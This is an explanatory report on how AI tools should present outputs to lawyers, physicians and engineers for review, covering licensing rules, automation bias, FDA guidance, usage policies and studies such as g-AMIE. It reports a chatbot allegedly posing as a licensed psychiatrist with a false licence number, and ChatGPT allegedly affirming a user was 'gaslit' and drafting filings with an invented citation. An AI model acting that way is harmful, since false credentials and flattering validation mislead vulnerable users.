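# Presenting AI Outputs to Licensed Professionals as Provisional Findings for Review

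## What a licensed professional's review is for

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools now draft legal memos, mark suspicious areas on medical scans and recommend treatments. Much of this work is legally reserved for licensed professionals, such as lawyers, physicians and engineers, who are authorised by a state or professional body and answer to it for how they do the work. When a professional uses an AI tool, the people who built, configured or bought it have already decided much about how she will see its output, such as whether she gets a finished document or only a warning, whether sources are included, and whether the output arrives before or after she has formed her own view.

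*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the rules on AI in the New York court system, found that courts and bar associations there treat careful human review as sufficient protection against AI errors. Whether it is sufficient depends on which errors a reviewer can catch, and that depends partly on how the AI tool presents its output.

### What a licence does

A licence restricts certain acts to qualified people and makes a named person answerable to clients, courts and a regulator for each of those acts.

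American states took time to reserve legal work for licensed lawyers. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, recounts that until the mid-1800s many states let almost anyone practise, and an 1842 New Hampshire law gave the right to every citizen over 21. Illinois was stricter. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), its Supreme Court refused a brief that an unlicensed agent had signed for the plaintiff, and said the rule protected litigants from the "mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Later laws also had a commercial side. Corporations had begun to compete with the bar by doing legal work without lawyers, and in 1917 Illinois banned them from selling legal services. A sceptic can fairly read some of this history as lawyers protecting their own business.

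The official rationale is still to protect the public. Comment 2 to the D.C. Bar's *Rule 5.5* justifies limiting practice to bar members as a protection against unqualified people. The Texas comment, in *V. Law Firms and Associations*, refers to court-imposed disciplinary standards of "competence, responsibility and accountability". Its drafters also concede that definitions of legal practice are often so broad as to be meaningless, so people building legal tools can't simply look up a list of acts reserved for lawyers.

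Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, quoted in TechTarget's *Pennsylvania vs. Character.AI*, prohibits practising medicine, or attempting to offer it, without a licence. The state has sued the company behind Character.AI, a platform for invented chatbot characters, over a "psychiatrist" that allegedly gave an investigator a false licence number. Other states have passed laws specifically about AI. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) describes an Illinois law of August 2025 under which only a licensed professional may offer therapy, and AI may provide only administrative or supplementary support. According to the California Board of Psychology, AI that claims to hold a board licence has counted as unlicensed practice in the state since January 2026.

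An AI tool has no licence or professional standing to lose, and clients cannot bring a complaint against it before a disciplinary board. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) described the approval of an AI-based law firm by England's solicitors' regulator in June 2025 as a landmark, but the regulator approved the firm, not its AI tool.

The closest parallel to AI in the older rules is the unlicensed human assistant. Under the D.C. comment, a lawyer may delegate functions to paraprofessionals as long as she supervises the work and keeps responsibility for it. The North Dakota Courts set a clearer limit: a lawyer may not delegate responsibility for a legal opinion or for the work product. Both rules concern people, but they apply fairly easily to software, which can do the drafting while the lawyer checks the result and takes responsibility for it.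 CLEAR, an association of professional regulators, takes the same position across professions. Under its principles, AI may assist a decision but cannot replace professional judgement, and licence holders should be able to explain how a tool informed their decisions.

People who represent themselves in court are an exception, since they need no licence and can file AI output that no professional has reviewed. A lawsuit by the insurer Nippon Life suggests what can happen when they do. Nippon alleges that a lawyer told his client that a signed release barred her from reopening a disability claim. According to the insurer, she uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit". It answered yes, and she dismissed the lawyer and used the chatbot to write more than 60 filings, at least one of which included an invented citation. Nippon is suing OpenAI, the chatbot's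 maker, for unauthorised practice of law among other things, and the case was still pending as of October 2026. The allegations may turn out to be wrong, but if they are true, the lawyer had already provided the check that the later filings lacked.

### A provisional finding and a disclaimer

A provisional finding is an AI output that a licensed professional (the reviewer) checks and then accepts, changes or rejects before anyone acts on it.

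Many tools print a disclaimer under each answer that AI makes mistakes and users should verify anything important. The disclaimer deals with blame for errors, but it doesn't help the reviewer of a forty-sentence answer decide which sentences deserve her time.

Suppose instead that a contract-review tool reports that the liability cap in clause 14 does not cover data breaches. To present this as a provisional finding, the tool would give its reading, the words it rests on and the definition in clause 2 that might defeat it. It would also keep the point out of the client's report until the lawyer had ruled on it. The lawyer would then have a specific claim to decide and know where to look. A buyer who is unsure whether a product offers provisional findings or just disclaimers can imagine deleting the cautionary wording and ask whether the reviewer's task would change.

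Disclaimers matter in litigation. Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist* reports that Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, is answering the suit partly by pointing to the notices that accompany every chat. The company argues that a user who knows an exchange is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. Legislators may narrow that defence. A bill that the New York Senate passed in May 2026 and sent to the Assembly would stop chatbot operators from disclaiming liability by telling consumers that they are dealing with a chatbot. Either way, the dispute is over who pays after harm has happened, whereas professional review is supposed to prevent the harm.

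### Trust and reliance

Williams distinguishes trust, which is an attitude towards a tool, from reliance, which is acting on the tool's output. The distinction comes from research on how people work with automation. Williams observes that the New York rules on AI hardly mention trust when they impose duties, since law regulates conduct, not attitudes.

People can rely on a tool they don't trust. A lawyer may distrust a drafting tool and still file what it wrote because the court's deadline is an hour away. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the pressures, besides trust, that lead people to rely on a system. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) adds the wish to avoid responsibility for a decision. A law firm therefore learns rather little from a survey of its lawyers' confidence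 in a product, and needs to know what they do when the product is wrong.

Five terms describe what can happen at that point and why.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Accepting AI output that is wrong | A doctor accepts an AI diagnosis that does not fit the patient's symptoms |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting or ignoring AI output that is right | A lawyer dismisses a correct warning that a filing is due on Friday |
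| Appropriate reliance | Accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, case by case | A lawyer keeps four sound citations in a draft and strikes a fifth that misstates its case |
| Automation bias | The tendency to follow an automated suggestion in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence | A physician skips her own check for drug interactions because the prescribing software showed no alert |
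| Anchoring | The pull that a first answer exerts on later judgement | A lawyer who would have valued a claim at $400,000 sees the tool's figure of $200,000 first and arrives at $230,000 |

Automation bias and anchoring are causes that work in different ways. The physician in the table never looked for herself. The lawyer valuing the claim did look, and may have worked hard, but she started from a bad number. Letting her reach a figure before she saw the tool's would probably help her more than telling her to be more careful.

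Over-reliance can also come from misunderstanding what the tool is. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) recounts that lawyers in the early court cases over invented citations often said they had taken the chatbot for something like Westlaw, a curated commercial database of legal authorities. A search of such a database returns cases that exist, whereas a language model produces plausible text, which can include the names of cases that don't exist.

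Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of research on human decisions with AI support, that someone who accepts everything from an accurate system will score well but is merely complying, rather than relying on it appropriately. If a tool is right nine times in ten, a reviewer who approves all of its output is also right nine times in ten, but she contributes nothing because she approves the errors her employer wanted a reviewer to catch.

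Accepting a wrong AI output can do more harm than rejecting a correct one. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study of chatbots for community health workers, argues that over-reliance is the greater concern. A worker who rejects a correct answer can still fall back on her training, supervisors and peers, but one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. The argument applies to lawyers and physicians only if they have a similar fallback. If a firm has stopped keeping its own diary of deadlines because the software keeps one, a lawyer who ignores a correct warning has no other record to fall back on.

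### An invented case and a missing one

Suppose a partner asks whether a non-compete agreement binds a former employee. An AI tool returns a six-page memo that answers yes and cites five cases, one of which does not exist. The memo also omits a decision from last year in which the state's highest court held agreements of this kind void. That decision is controlling, meaning that lower courts in the state must follow it.

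The invented case is an error of commission, a mistake present in the output, as are misquotations and misstated holdings. The absent decision is an error of omission, something the output should contain but does not.

A reviewer can catch the invented case because its name and citation are in the memo. She searches for them in Westlaw and finds no such decision. She doesn't need to suspect that citation in particular, because there are only five and she can look up every one. A misstated holding takes longer to catch because she has to read the case, but she still knows which case to read.

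Nothing in the memo points her to the missing decision, and the four real cases did support the answer yes until last year. Williams concludes that a reviewer can find what is absent only by redoing the work the tool was meant to do, so reviewing the output alone cannot suffice even in principle. In practice reviewers do a little better. An experienced employment lawyer may remember the decision, and a citator, a service that lists later rulings citing a given case, may lead her to it from one of the other four. But both routes rely on knowledge from outside the memo, and a junior lawyer, or a senior one working outside her own field, has less of it. Gerald Lebovits, a New York judge whom Williams cites, has singled out the neglect of controlling appellate authority as a major fault of AI-generated filings.

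Medical software also makes both kinds of error. Marking a harmless shadow as a tumour is an error of commission, and leaving a tumour unmarked is an error of omission. But a radiologist has the whole scan and can examine the unmarked parts, while a legal memo doesn't include the thousands of court decisions that the tool passed over. Findings about what radiologists miss should therefore be applied to legal research with some caution.

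### Saving work and checking it

Checking the output takes up some of the time the tool was supposed to save. *Caveat Lector* (2024), an analysis of language models in legal practice, argues that a lawyer has to weigh the resources needed for verification against those needed to write the document in the ordinary way. If *t* is the time it takes to get the output, *v* the time to verify it and *w* the time to do the work unaided, the tool saves time only when *t* + *v* < *w*.

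In an invented but plausible example, the non-compete memo takes six hours by hand, and the tool returns it in ten minutes. Looking up the five citations and reading the cases takes ninety minutes, so the tool saves more than four hours. If the reviewer also repeats the search for controlling authority, which takes three and a half hours, the tool saves only fifty minutes. Williams calls this the verification-value paradox, in which the tools' efficiency gives lawyers more reason to verify by hand, and the verifying often uses up most of what they gained. Lawyers still have to verify, because they cannot delegate their duties of competence and of candour towards the court.

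An AI tool's output has to be definite enough to save the reviewer work while still letting her check it. If the tool returns a polished brief, she doesn't have to draft one, but she will find it hard to check. A list of topics worth considering will seldom be wrong, but she still has to do the whole job herself.

On Williams's account, a lawyer has several options when verification takes a lot of work. She can decline the task, do it without the tool, verify everything, or verify what she can and accept the remaining risk. She can also split the task and use the tool only for the parts where she has evidence that it is reliable and can verify the result. The tool's designers can help her most with splitting, since they decide where one part ends and the next begins.

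Designers and buyers first decide which judgements stay with the professional, because presenting an answer well helps little if the tool should not have given one. They then choose whether the output is a flag, a recommendation or a finished draft, and after that how the tool states its confidence and what sources it gives the reviewer to check. Next, they decide whether the professional sees the output before or after forming her own view. They can say what her signature stands for only after making these decisions. Courts have already sanctioned lawyers who signed filings containing invented cases. Testing whether reviewers catch the errors comes last because it requires a working arrangement.

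## Deciding which judgements to leave to the professional

Every AI tool, even one that only looks things up, makes some judgements before the professional sees its output. Anyone deciding which judgements to leave to her must first know which ones the tool already makes.

### From retrieving to acting

Suppose a client wants to leave his job for a competitor. His contract has a non-compete clause and names the law of one state, but he works in another. His lawyer could use an AI tool in any of seven roles.

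| Role | What the tool produces | What it has already judged |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Court decisions on non-compete clauses | Which state's law applies, which decisions are relevant and which come first |
| Extract | The clause's length, territory and exceptions | Which passages make up the restriction, and whether a later amendment changed them |
| Flag | A warning that a two-year ban is unusually long | What length is normal, and that the unmarked clauses need no warning |
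| List options | Negotiate a release, ask a court to void the clause, or wait until it expires | Which courses are realistic enough to list |
| Recommend | Advice to negotiate a release | How to weigh cost, delay and risk for this client |
| Draft | A letter proposing a release | Which facts to assert and what to concede |
| Act | The same letter, sent to the employer | That the letter is ready and nobody needs to see it first |

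Each role usually includes judgements from the roles above it. The drafted letter depends on the judgement that negotiating is the right course, even if nobody asked the tool for a recommendation. It also depends on a judgement about which state's law applies. A lawyer who edits the letter for tone can approve both judgements without noticing them.

The choice of law is particularly easy to miss. If the tool searches under the law that the contract names, but the courts where the client works would refuse to apply that law, every case in the results can be irrelevant even if it is real and accurately summarised. A tool can easily expose the choice by showing above the results which state's law it assumed and letting the lawyer change it. It should also show the date range of the search and the version of the contract from which it took a clause, and let the lawyer change both.

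Flagging some items also means judging the ones left unmarked. A tool that flags three clauses out of forty has treated the other thirty-seven as unremarkable, and a hurried lawyer may do the same.

The table orders roles by how much the tool decides, not by how much harm it can do. A tool that extracts the wrong filing deadline can lose a client's case, while one that sends appointment reminders on its own does little damage. Risk also varies within a role. In technology-assisted review, software sorts a fixed set of documents by whether they matter to a lawsuit. Because the set is fixed, lawyers can measure what share of the relevant documents the software found. Williams points out that a generated document has no such total. Finding every non-compete clause in a client's 4,000 contracts is therefore safer to hand over than finding every court decision relevant to such a clause, though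 both are retrieval.

### Recommendations that a professional can check

Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the national ethics guidance on generative AI for American lawyers, how much lawyers must check a tool's output depends on the tool and the task. According to Williams, the opinion requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, for which they may draw on other people's expertise. They may check less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the results. The opinion also tells lawyers not to leave advice to clients to a tool alone.

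A firm that has tested a tool on a hundred of its own leases might spot-check the rent figures the tool extracts, but those tests would not justify spot-checking its advice on whether a lease is enforceable.

Lawyers seldom have the evidence to judge what is proportionate. Williams found that existing studies measure how often particular legal tools failed at one point in time, but not how serious the failures were or how easily a reviewer would notice them. Official approval doesn't supply this evidence either. When the New York courts' technology division approves a tool for judges and staff, it confirms that the tool is technologically safe to use, not that it suits any particular task. The courts' interim policy does rule out general-purpose AI tools for legal research and writing, and it treats translation and transcription as less sensitive. A law firm that hasn't tested a tool itself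 would be wise to use it only for work that a lawyer can check in full.

Medicine has a more detailed test, although it serves a different purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software that supports clinical decisions from that category. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software qualifies. Hospitals can still use software that fails the test, but it remains a device under FDA oversight.

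The version in force, which FDA (2026) issued on 29 January, interprets four conditions in the statute. Software must meet all of them:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors and laboratory tests.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional without replacing or directing her judgement.
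4. It enables her to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

FDA's advice on independent review is specific enough for other professions to borrow. Developers should state who the software is for, what information it needs, and how they built and validated it. The output should include the relevant facts about the patient and anything missing or unexpected in the data. To avoid information overload, FDA recommends putting what matters most to the decision first and keeping further detail available.

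Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails FDA's condition on independent review, because FDA does not accept that a clinician has time to review the output in an emergency, and because urgency increases automation bias. FDA would not enforce the device rules against a tool that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking history and test results, but it would regulate the same tool as a device if the prediction covered the next 24 hours. The software's input also matters. Software may turn a radiologist's written findings into a report with a suggested diagnosis, but if it produces the findings from the scan itself, it is a device.

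FDA's guidance has become more permissive since 2022 about tools that give a single answer. *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, from the consultancy Hardian Health, describes the new text as more explicitly allowing them. A specific diagnostic or treatment output still formally fails the condition on recommendations, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. A tool may therefore recommend a particular antibiotic for a physician to consider. But the tool has already made an important judgement out of the physician's sight, namely that only one option is appropriate.

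FDA's revised guidance keeps the restriction on urgent decisions. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, explains that FDA moved the restriction from the condition on recommendations to the condition on independent review, and still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical. FDA first issued the revised text on 6 January without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls that unusual for changes of this size.

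FDA's test concerns what the software is intended to let a physician do. A physician may have the guideline, the inputs and the missing values in front of her and still click "accept" without reviewing them. FDA says only that some developers may need to run usability tests.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of the risk of automation bias. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps judges research and apply the law, but it does not mention lawyers' own research tools.

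These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Even then, knowing about automation bias will be weak protection for an overseer who has two minutes per case.

### Involvement before the output exists

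Engineers work under a stricter rule called responsible charge, which requires them to take part in the work as it develops. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American professional body, defines it as active engagement "from conception to completion". Under that definition, an engineer who only reviews drawings after somebody else has prepared them is not in responsible charge.

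NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* applies the rule to an environmental engineer whose mentor used to check the engineer's drafts but has retired. At a site with contaminated groundwater, the engineer uses AI software to prepare a report on the contaminant and the monitoring data, as well as plans and specifications for changes to the groundwater infrastructure.

The engineer checks the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, but only skims the plans and adjusts some elements to fit the site. The client then finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features that local regulations require.

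NSPE's ethics board accepted in principle the engineer's use of AI to draft the report, though it faulted the engineer for uploading the client's data without permission and for leaving out technical citations. It found the handling of the plans unethical because the engineer had not kept responsible charge. The board compared AI to an engineering intern, whose supervisor sets guidelines and constraints at the start, challenges the intern's proposals and accepts a solution only after understanding it.

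The board's reasoning leaves some doubt about how much timing matters. The engineer reviewed both the plans and the report after the software had drafted them, yet the board held that the report remained under the engineer's direction and control. The depth of the review and the engineer's knowledge of the site seem to have mattered as much as early involvement.

State rules can be more explicit. NCDOT's *Ethics Program 2026* (2026), training material from North Carolina's transport department, summarises a state rule requiring the engineer to have authority to change or reject both work in progress and the final product, and to be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions.

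A design tool that returns finished plans for approval does not fit such a rule well. It would fit better if it first prompted the engineer for the site's constraints and the applicable safety code, then stopped for a decision on the layout before producing specifications. The engineer could then notice that a required safety feature was missing from the brief while it was still easy to add.

Lawyers have no equivalent rule, and partners routinely sign briefs that associates wrote. The closest thing in the New York record is a conclusion by the courts' advisory committee on AI, reported by Williams, that a judge may delegate drafting to AI but not judgement. The two can be hard to separate, because a draft opinion has to include a decision on who wins. A judge has clearly kept the judgement if she settles the outcome and the reasons before asking for a draft, but this is much less clear if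 she asks for a draft first and then finds it persuasive.

### Review before advice reaches the client

AI developers set their own requirements in their terms of use. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, prohibit building or offering tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also prohibit automating high-stakes actions in law, medicine and other sensitive areas without human review. The policies bar anyone from stating or implying that the AI holds professional credentials.

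Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes the previous wording, which barred people from using OpenAI's services to provide licensed advice without a professional. The new text is narrower because it concerns those who build or offer tools for others. It appears not to cover someone who asks ChatGPT about his own lease. OpenAI does not define "appropriate involvement", so a company selling a legal tool has to decide whether a lawyer must approve each answer or only the tool's general design.

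Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to meaningfully review each high-risk recommendation, with authority to change it, before anyone uses it to implement a decision or gives it as advice to an individual who might rely on it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence where the law requires one for the work. The individual must also be told that AI was involved. In legal work, the requirement covers advice on a person's rights or on a specific matter, and documents for that person to sign or file. In medicine, it covers diagnosis, treatment changes and the interpretation of symptoms or test results.

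ConductAtlas, a service that tracks usage terms, gives the policy's effective date as 12 November 2026 in *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Anthropic's earlier announcement, *Usage policy update*, applied the requirements only to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses. The current policy applies to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation.

Internal drafting, research and summarising are exempt as long as they are not the final advice delivered. A lawyer can therefore have Anthropic's model Claude write a research memo for her own file without triggering the requirement, but she must review any advice letter it writes to an individual client.

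Anthropic also waives prior review for some decisions that go wholly in the individual's favour, where the law allows it. An insurer may let the model approve payment of a claim, or authorise care that a clinician has ordered, without a person checking first. A partial approval still needs review. If the model wrongly approves a treatment, the insurer loses money, but a wrong refusal may leave a patient without care.

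These policies are contract terms, and the usual penalty for breaking them is losing access to the product. Both companies say their rules do not replace legal requirements. Complying with the rules would not satisfy an engineer's duty of responsible charge either, because both companies accept a professional who becomes involved only at the end.

### A system that withholds advice from patients

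*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a medical system that withholds advice from the patient until a physician approves it. The team, mostly at Google, built the system, g-AMIE (guardrailed Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model that Google has since superseded.

The system first interviews the patient by text about symptoms, medical history and medication. Once it has enough information, it forms a provisional list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to tell them apart. It then summarises the conversation, asks the patient to correct any mistakes and explains that a physician will see the transcript.

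During the interview, the system must not give individual medical advice, which the researchers define as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. Patients often ask what is wrong with them, and a model trained to be helpful may answer, so the researchers did not rely on the interviewing component to follow this instruction. A separate component checks every reply before the patient sees it and revises it up to three times if it contains advice.

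After the interview, the system writes a note in a standard medical format, covering what the patient reports, the objective findings, an assessment and a plan. It also drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and next steps. An overseeing physician sees the note, the message and the full transcript on one screen. She can edit the note and the message, then either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

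Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement on 60 invented cases, with trained actors as patients. They compared g-AMIE with 20 primary care physicians with up to about five years' experience, and with a group of 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, both human groups had to take a history without giving advice and then write a note and a message. Twenty physicians with more experience oversaw the cases without knowing whether each came from the AI or a person, and independent physicians rated the results.

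| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations free of individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Cases in which the overseer's edits did not improve the diagnosis | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
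| Overall quality after oversight rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

An automated rater, not a person, scored the first-choice diagnoses, though human raters also preferred g-AMIE's.

Withholding advice mostly worked, but some advice still got through in one in ten consultations, even with a dedicated check on every reply. A law firm planning an intake chatbot that must not give legal advice should expect it to give some anyway, and test for this with clients who push for an answer.

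The system also made unstated judgements when it chose which questions to ask. Each case came with ten "red flag" symptoms that an interviewer ought to ask about. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the human groups. The overseeing physician could read the whole transcript, but it lacked the answers to any questions the system had skipped. If she noticed a gap, she could request a follow-up.

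The physician's edits made the diagnosis worse in 21.7% of g-AMIE's cases and improved it in only about 7%. Independent raters approved of the final decision in just half of g-AMIE's cases, and their main objection was that the physician had edited the notes badly. Some edits did help, since physicians often added advice to escalate a case to more urgent care and removed some invented details. Still, most of the advantage in diagnosis came from the AI's draft, and the physician contributed mainly by taking responsibility for it.

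Overseeing g-AMIE took physicians about 40% less time than conducting a full text consultation, though that figure comes from a comparison with an earlier study. Overseeing g-AMIE also took slightly longer than overseeing the human groups, probably because its notes were wordier.

The study has serious limits as evidence about practice. Actors followed scripts, each case had a known answer, and nobody examined a patient in person. The human groups worked under an unfamiliar restriction, and the researchers say the design probably underestimates clinicians. The study also had no group in which g-AMIE's drafts went to patients without oversight, so it measures what the physicians' edits changed but not whether their presence prevented harm. Legal intake is similar enough to the interview that the design is worth copying, but the accuracy figures don't apply to legal advice.

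### Where to draw the line

A designer choosing a role for a tool can ask whether the professional could check the output, whether anyone could undo an action based on it, and whether the answer depends on facts or values that the tool lacks.

One way to test whether a professional can check an output is to suppose it is wrong and work out how she would discover that. She needs the relevant knowledge, access to the sources and enough time. A property lawyer can compare an extracted rent figure with the lease in seconds. If the output is that a foreign court would enforce the lease, she may be unable to check this without hiring a foreign lawyer. The firm then has to budget for that lawyer or limit the tool to a smaller role, such as listing foreign decisions, though even that list may omit the one that matters.

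Reversibility depends on who has seen the output. A lawyer can delete a bad draft, but once the other side has read a letter conceding a point, she can't erase what they learned from it. Designers can sometimes make an act reversible by holding an email for an hour before sending it, or by preparing a court filing and leaving the lawyer to submit it. The g-AMIE screen similarly holds the message until the physician approves it.

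Some questions depend on information that no document contains. Whether the client with the non-compete clause should sue depends on how soon he needs the new job and how he would cope with two years of litigation. The tool can request some of this information. The FDA's guidance gives the example of software that considers a patient's preferences when proposing a treatment plan for cognitive impairment, and leaves the clinician to revise and finalise the plan. If the tool can't get the information, it can list the options with the fact each depends on, such as whether the new employer will wait until the clause expires.

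Applied to some ordinary legal tasks, these questions might lead to the following limits.

| Task | Can the lawyer check it? | Can anyone undo it? | What the tool may lack | Reasonable limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking rent and dates from a lease | Yes, in minutes | Yes, before anyone uses the figures | Later amendments | Extract |
| Advising on a settlement offer | Partly | Not once the client has signed | The client's finances and appetite for risk | List options |
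| Writing a motion on a familiar issue | Yes, with some research | Yes, until filing | The strategy for the case | Draft, after the lawyer has chosen the motion |
| Filing the motion | Only before it happens | Often not | Whether the client has agreed | Prepare the filing and leave submission to the lawyer |

The limits on what the tool does can change. Under Opinion 512, good test results on a task can justify less checking, and a firm with such results might let the tool do more. Better performance on legal questions in general would not be enough, because the tool would still lack information about what this client wants.

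### Whether withholding wastes a capable model

A critic of these limits could point to g-AMIE. The system ranked the correct diagnosis first far more often than either human group did, and experienced physicians made its diagnoses worse about three times as often as they improved them. If a patient could get a more accurate answer sooner by going directly to the machine, making him wait for a physician looks wasteful. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer has an even stronger complaint, because he has no professional to approve the advice.

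A system can withhold a recommendation from the client and still give it to the professional. For example, g-AMIE used provisional diagnoses to choose its questions, then gave its diagnosis and plan to the physician for approval. This made use of the model's ability, and the patient only had to wait longer for an answer.

The figures are also too weak to support removing the physician. They come from scripted cases, and the system's first choice was wrong in nearly one case in five. It would be better to improve the review, for instance by asking the physician to point to something in the transcript whenever she changes a diagnosis. If a hospital then found that physicians still made its own patients' diagnoses worse, it could defend their edits only by arguing that somebody must answer for the result, and it would have to decide whether that justifies the delay.

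None of this helps the tenant without a lawyer. His only choice may be between unreviewed advice and no advice, so a rule that assumes a professional is available can leave him worse off. General explanations of the law, which Anthropic's policy allows without review, meet only part of his need.

Withholding a recommendation from the professional herself is justified in fewer situations. The case for it is strong when she could not tell a good recommendation from a bad one, or when the answer depends on what the client wants and nobody has asked yet. If the only worry is that the recommendation will anchor her judgement, the designer can delay it instead of removing it.

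## Choosing between a flag, a recommendation and a finished draft

A tool can present its conclusions to a professional in several forms. Descriptive output reports only what the tool detected, while prescriptive output recommends an action. A finished draft goes further by completing the work, so the professional only has to approve or change it.

### One finding in four forms

Suppose a hospital plans to pay $40,000 a month for software to store patient records. Clause 11 of the supplier's draft contract reads: "The Supplier's total liability under this Agreement shall not exceed the fees paid in the three months before the claim arose." The hospital's lawyer runs the contract through an AI tool, which finds that the cap comes to about $120,000 and has no exception for data breaches.

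| Form | What the lawyer reads | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Clause 11 caps the supplier's total liability at three months' fees, about $120,000, with no exception for data breaches. | Decide whether this matters to the hospital, choose a response and write it |
| List of options | The same facts, then: accept the cap, ask for a higher one, ask for an exception for data breaches, or insure against the difference. | Consider whether the list is complete, choose and write |
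| Recommendation | Ask the supplier to exclude data breaches from the cap in clause 11. | Test the advice against the hospital's aims and the rest of the contract, then write the change |
| Finished redline | Clause 11 in tracked changes, with "twelve months" in place of "three months" and a new ending: "except that this limit does not apply to a breach of clause 9 (data protection)". | Work out which decisions the new wording contains, check each one, and accept or alter the text |

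The redline leaves her the least to write, but it contains the most assumptions for her to uncover: that the hospital should object, that twelve months' fees are enough for ordinary claims, that liability for data breaches should be unlimited, and that clause 9 covers every breach that matters. The flag contains none of these assumptions, although it does reflect a judgment that clause 11 deserved a mention.

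Suppose the tool overlooked Schedule 3, which sets a separate limit of $5 million for data breaches and overrides clause 11. The flag is still accurate about clause 11 but gives a misleading picture of the contract. To decide whether the cap matters, the lawyer has to work out what the hospital could recover after a breach, which may lead her to Schedule 3. With the redline, she is more likely to ask whether the new wording is good, which she can answer by reading only clause 11. If she then sends the redline, the supplier will learn that she missed the schedule.

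Lawyers may not behave this way. Most of the experiments on how professionals respond to different forms of AI advice come from medicine.

### An experiment with biased advice

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes a web experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight invented summaries of calls to a crisis hotline, all about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

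A baseline group decided without AI. Four other groups saw advice from a language model, each with a different combination of model version and form of advice. The researchers had trained one version to suggest the police much more often for African-American or Muslim men, while the other version treated these men the same as others. The advice was either a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). When the model's output was medical help, the recommendation groups saw advice to send it and the flag groups saw no flag.

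The table shows the odds ratio for the effect of a suggestion to call the police. A ratio of 1 means the suggestion made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled the odds of calling. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Participants | Recommendation, unbiased AI | Recommendation, biased AI | Flag, unbiased AI | Flag, biased AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |
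| Non-experts | 2.87 (1.95–4.21) | 3.82 (2.66–5.48) | 1.18 (0.80–1.73) | 0.99 (0.69–1.43) |

For example, if clinicians would otherwise have called the police in 30% of cases, an odds ratio of 2.74 would raise that to 54%, and one of 1.57 to 40%.

Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts were more likely to call the police for African-American or Muslim men. With biased recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high when the summary mentioned that the man was Muslim. For non-experts, the ratios were 1.55 and 1.72. With biased flags, none of these ratios differed reliably from 1. Clinical experience gave little protection against biased recommendations, but presenting the advice as flags instead seemed to help both groups.

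A flag for violence pointed to the police about as clearly as a recommendation did, since the instructions linked violence to calling the police. But a flag left the participant to judge from the call summary whether the man really seemed dangerous, while a recommendation already included that judgment. Adam and colleagues similarly suggest that flags left people enough leeway to correct the model's mistakes, though the experiment didn't test this explanation. They are also unsure why clinicians followed the unbiased flags but not the biased ones. They guess that clinicians found it unreasonable to call the police as often as the biased model suggested.

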